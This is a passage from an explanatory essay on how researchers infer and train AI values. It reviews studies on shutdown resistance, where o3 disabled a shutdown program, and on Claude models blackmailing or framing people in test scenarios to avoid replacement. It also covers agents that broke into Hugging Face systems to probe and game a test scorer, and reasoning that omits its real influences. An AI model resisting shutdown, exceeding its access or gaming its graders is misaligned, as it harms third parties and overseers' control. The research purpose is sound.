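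### Preferences on paper

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had put in the instructions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they described 500 possible outcomes and asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many different pairs. They then gave each outcome an average value, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

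P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the difference in value into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is one half.

The formula fitted larger and more capable models better. These models were also less likely to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the largest did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

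Consistency like this does not show that the model values anything. A program that always picked the longer description would also choose consistently, and the formula would fit its choices very well. Rewording the descriptions would expose this, because a real preference should stay the same when only the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues tried several such changes, including other languages and different labels for the options, and found that the values stayed broadly similar. They also asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent.

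Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express in surveys can depend heavily on the format of the question. They also re-examined GPT-4o's choices between lives, and the differences between countries largely disappeared when the model could say that it had no preference. This matters because someone forced to choose between two lives may pick one for a trivial reason without thinking that it is worth more.

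These findings are compatible. A model can have a stable tendency to choose one country over another when it has to, even if it would otherwise decline to choose. Such questions don't show whether the preference guides anything else. If GPT-4o valued some lives ten times as much as others, we would expect this to affect the medical advice it gives and the charities it recommends. The coin experiment with Claude gives a little more evidence of this kind of influence, since the preference appeared in a setting where nobody had asked about it.

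### Resisting shutdown

Researchers have also disagreed about why models sometimes prevent a shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown program and carried on. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Some people concluded that o3 was trying to survive.

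Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suggested that the models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it wasn't clear which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting, as did o3 and the smaller o4-mini. This is good evidence against a strong desire to survive, because a model with that desire would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification. It doesn't show that the models had no goal, since wanting to follow instructions would explain why a clearer instruction changed what they did.

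Palisade then tested more models and more versions of the instructions. In some versions, a model sabotaged the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were also more likely to resist if the prompt said that they would never run again. A desire to survive would explain this, but a model might also be continuing a familiar story about a machine that fears death. More strangely, models obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the *system prompt*, where developers put standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. Neither a desire to survive nor a desire to obey would explain that. So ambiguity explains the original experiment better than self-preservation does, but it probably doesn't explain the results for every model and every version.

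### Stated reasoning as evidence of motive

The reasoning that many models write before they act may not settle such disputes, because it can omit what influenced them. People, too, sometimes sincerely cite reasons that did not move them, like the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

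A model may also write down a motive it doesn't have. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude such a goal. The model had to name a secret goal to complete the sentence, and it used a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world.

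Stated reasoning still has some value as evidence despite these results. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but a complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing anything down. Smith and colleagues say that current models reliably state their deceptive intentions when they deceive strategically, and struggle to take complex actions without putting their intentions into words. They don't expect this to be true of all future models. For now, written reasoning is probably better evidence about a long plan than about a quick choice.

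We can also test whether the reasoning matters by changing it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. When the answer stays the same however we change the reasoning, the reasoning cannot have produced it. Claude's "No" to 3 + 5 = 8 is an extreme example, since the model had just reached the opposite conclusion.

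### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI initially said that the agents had done it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, later investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

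Either motive would explain the break-in and serve the further aim of getting a good score, but we would expect different behaviour from each. An agent that wants the solutions should look for them, submit them and then lose interest. An agent that wants to understand the scorer should care which answers the scorer accepts and why, and might submit an answer it expects to fail just to see what happens.

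Some of the reported behaviour fits the second motive better. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat and divided the work of learning how to exploit the scoring system. Some of the problems were impossible, so there may have been no genuine solution to steal. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", stalled, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. Failing would not help anyone steal solutions, but it could help the other agents understand the scorer. The agent's agreement could also just show that it tended to go along with the group.

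Much of the evidence for the motive comes from what the agents wrote, which was far too much for three investigators to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyse it. Mother Jones quotes them as admitting they were "not confident we would have detected it" if the model had lied in its analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, also says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which he calls "very credulous". If the agents had told one another that the attack was research, the model would probably have repeated the claim. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into other systems for about two months and may have begun with a different aim.

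METR's conclusion is still more plausible than the original explanation, because it accounts for the experiments on the scorer as well as the break-in. A better test would be to run the same models again, which METR had already argued outside investigators should be able to do after serious incidents, as The Decoder reports. Investigators could tell one group of agents exactly how the scorer worked while keeping the solutions secret, and give another group the solutions while keeping the scorer secret. If only the group that knew about the scorer no longer tried to break in, this would support METR's account. If neither group tried, the agents probably wanted a good score and would have used either the scorer or the solutions to get one. Even then, the result would be only indirect evidence about the July attack, which different agents may have joined for different reasons.

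## Training a model on reasons compared with training it on behaviour

Researchers who study a finished model have to infer its goals from its behaviour, but developers can also choose what it learns. They could train two copies of a model to refuse the same bad requests, but teach only one why it should refuse. If instilling a value differs in practice from instilling a tendency, the copies should behave alike in familiar situations and differently in new ones. Two copies that learned different reasons for the same behaviour should also behave differently in new situations, much as Ana might laugh at the manager out of either loyalty or spite, but her reason would affect how she treated her friend afterwards.

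### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

Some companies set out in a document, called a *Model Spec* or *constitution*, how a model should behave. They then *fine-tune* the model (train it further) on example conversations in which an assistant follows the document. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that these examples don't show clearly enough which principles are behind the behaviour, because many different principles would produce the same answers. They therefore add a stage before fine-tuning, called *midtraining*, in which the model trains on a large and varied collection of AI-written documents about the spec and the reasons behind it.

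They first tried this with cheese, writing two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They based the preferences in one spec on valuing cheap, widely available things, and in the other on valuing American culture. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

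The copies diverged on subjects that the cheese conversations didn't cover. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, Li and colleagues trained some models on the documents and ordinary fine-tuning data, without the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The results are averages over four training runs.

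The only obvious connection between a taste for cream cheese and support for cheap transport is a value that covers both, so this is the kind of divergence the prediction requires. Because these opinions are harmless, Li and colleagues also used a harder test, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model that knows little about its situation should not assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges with a user, quite unlike the test.

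| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Some of this advantage comes from needing less fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues increased the data to as many as 80,000 examples, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up for the Qwen3 model, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero.

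They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer specs improved behaviour in the email test compared with the bare rules. The explanations helped most where a model had to interpret a rule, and had a clearer advantage in preventing models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the subrules and 2 per cent with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

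### Refusing to blackmail, with and without deliberation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Anthropic. In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

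The researchers first generated similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses while instructing the assistant to care about things like honesty, openness and human oversight, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but it deliberated more about ethics. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

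Both sets of responses contained some ethical reasoning, though the second had more, and probably better, reasoning. In one of the plainer responses in the first set, the assistant declines to sabotage a rival system because this would "compromise my integrity".

Kutasov and colleagues next trained the model on conversations less like the test. In these "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. In one conversation, a security expert for a power grid asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier automatic shutdown, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. Training on about 3 million *tokens* (words and pieces of words) of such advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. Reaching the same level with dilemmas resembling the test took about 85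 million tokens.

The researchers then ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of behaviour. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of dilemmas. So models that did equally well on the original tests differed elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, shows the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. But these two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

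### Other explanations of the improvement

The deliberative responses may have been better in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results with 8,000 conversations in every set, so the number of conversations doesn't explain the difference, but their quality might. To make the difficult-advice set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself and the clarity of the writing, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

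Variety may matter as well. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety training, and models then improved somewhat faster on the tests, even though a list of tools gives no reason to avoid blackmail. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements well beyond the areas used in training. Evidently, models can improve broadly without training on documents that explain values. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model on equally long and careful responses that refuse blackmail for silly reasons. If that model did just as well, the content of the reasons could not explain the improvement.

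Another possibility is that the models learned to write like someone deliberating about ethics, since models do copy surface patterns. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification. Each training example was sensible, but the model began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" This was closer to a behavioural tendency than to the good judgement the developers had hoped to instil.

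A habit of writing about ethics could still improve behaviour, because a model's next words depend on what it has already written. But Li and colleagues found that midtraining followed by fine-tuning without written reasoning worked better than fine-tuning with written reasoning but without midtraining. This suggests that imitation isn't the whole explanation. The midtraining documents did contain reasoning that the model could have imitated, but it wasn't written as an assistant thinking before it acts.

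The models might also have become better at recognising tests. They could have noticed that a story about an engineer's affair and an imminent shutdown looked like a trap, even though they can't have learned about this blackmail test in their original training, which took place before Anthropic published it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, makes this worry more serious. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on as many about systems that behaved badly. In conversation tests, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, and usually about as well as each other. In tests with agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour of any kind may make it more salient to a model, or make the model more alert to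 tests.

These documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of a spec, so the result doesn't refute Li and colleagues. It is more relevant to another Anthropic experiment, in which a mixture of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on this mixture with models trained without such documents, but they would also need to compare them with models trained on stories about AI systems that behave badly.

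Anthropic wrote the constitution, chose the tests and assessed its own models, largely with the help of other Claude models. If those models share an error about what counts as good behaviour, it could affect both the training data and the assessment. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss situations in which Claude would do harm. Outsiders can repeat Li and colleagues' experiments, which used public models, but not the training of Claude.

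### What happened when others tried it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, largely confirmed the results of the email test. They tested the models that Li and colleagues had released. After both midtraining and fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 took harmful action about 3 per cent of the time and Qwen3 about 11 per cent, close to the published figures.

The cheese experiment held up less well. Documents praising American culture might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. Li and colleagues claim something more interesting, that the documents change what the model learns *from* the cheese conversations. If *T* measures how strongly a model shows the value, the size of this second effect is

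(*T* with both − *T* with cheese only) − (*T* with documents only − *T* with neither).

Suppose a model scores 50 with neither kind of training, 50 with cheese only, 60 with documents only and 75 with both. The documents add 10 points by themselves and 25 points when the model also trains on cheese, so the second effect is the difference, 15 points. Baines and colleagues estimated this effect for six models and both values. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed it for American culture but not for affordability, and Mistral-Nemo did the opposite. The individual figures are uncertain because they had to reconstruct some of the materials and trained each version only once. But the effect looks less reliable than it did in the original demonstration with one small model.

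They also invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a Charter for sharing out work, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, one of the Charter models followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the matching profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues reported the same divergence.

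Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the altered Charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the Charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

This is bad news for anyone relying on midtraining, but it doesn't show that the original behaviour was a mere tendency. Further training changes a model without giving it reasons to change its mind. If a drug made Ana disloyal, we could not conclude that she had never been loyal. The documents also described the clerks' basic aim as applying the Charter exactly, without explaining what was good about its rules, so they resembled Li and colleagues' bare rules more than their explained ones. Midtraining gave some protection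 in the email test. With 2 per cent of contrary examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31 per cent of the time after midtraining and 65 per cent of the time without it.

A model can learn what a document recommends without acting on it. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that displayed good traits, which improved its behaviour on all four alignment tests. Midtraining helped on most of them, but early midtrained versions could list the traits without reliably showing them. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a related gap in Claude, whose answers differed depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

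### Why good generalisation is not enough

A model might refuse blackmail in every new situation because it has learned what its human and automated graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this motive in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. If the experimenters had seen only the copy that expected a reward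 for honesty, they might have thought that it valued keeping promises.

Training on behaviour can also have wide effects when nobody has explained any reasons. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each change affected their adherence to 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted how training on one affected the other (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between a model's internal activity when applying them predicted it much better (0.45). A model may therefore not generalise along the lines of the reasons we wrote down. However, comparing descriptions is a crude way to compare reasons, and these models had not trained on documents explaining the values.

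A better experiment would combine the cheese specs with Højmark and colleagues' method. After the two copies have learned to prefer cream cheese, researchers would use further documents to change a belief that matters to only one of the values. In one condition, cream cheese and Brie would swap prices, in another they would swap countries of origin, and in a third the graders would start to reward choosing Brie. The researchers would then let each copy order food for a party.

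| What moves the model | Prices swap | Origins swap | Graders reward Brie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | Orders Brie | Orders cream cheese | Orders cream cheese |
| American culture | Orders cream cheese | Orders Brie | Orders cream cheese |
| A fixed preference for cream cheese | Orders cream cheese | Orders cream cheese | Orders cream cheese |
| The graders' approval | Depends on what it thinks they want | Depends on what it thinks they want | Orders Brie |

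The documents should not mention the model's preferences, and should only imply the new prices, perhaps by reporting a tax on fresh cheeses. Otherwise the model could pass by matching the word "cheap". Højmark and colleagues prefer documents to instructions because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test, and both reasons apply here too.

Researchers could test the refusal to blackmail in a similar way. They could teach one copy of a model that blackmail is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and another that it is wrong because it resists legitimate oversight. They could then give both copies a chance to avoid replacement by secretly copying themselves, which would hurt nobody. Only the second copy was taught a reason that also applies here. If it refuses and the first does not, they probably refused to blackmail for different reasons.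 If both refuse, they may have acquired a general habit of caution, or the first may have had other reasons from its earlier training.

### Character as stable behaviour

Some writers define the character of AI systems without reference to reasons. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. They say an AI system that rigidly followed fixed rules would have a character. For Goldie, by contrast, traits belong to someone's character only if they respond to reasons.

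MacAskill and Davidson also attribute character to the whole system, which includes the model and the software around it, such as filters that block some of its outputs. Suppose a model writes a blackmail message and a filter stops it. The system is reliably disposed not to blackmail anyone, although the model tried to. On the behavioural definition, the filter contributes to the system's character just as the model does. Alvarez, however, would not call a frightened person brave if other people had to hold her in place.

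This definition suits their purpose, which is to work out how AI systems will affect society. If a general asks an AI system to help him stage a coup, whether it refuses matters more than why. But MacAskill and Davidson also point out that some of the most consequential situations, such as constitutional crises, are rare. Developers therefore have to use tests to predict what a system will do in one. One system may refuse to help with coups because its rules list them, and another because it responds to the reasons for keeping power under the law. Both would refuse a general who used the word "coup", but if he asked for help with "temporary emergency measures", only the second might see what was wrong. The two systems would then have different characters even on the behavioural definition, but a developer who had tested only open requests for a coup would not know it.
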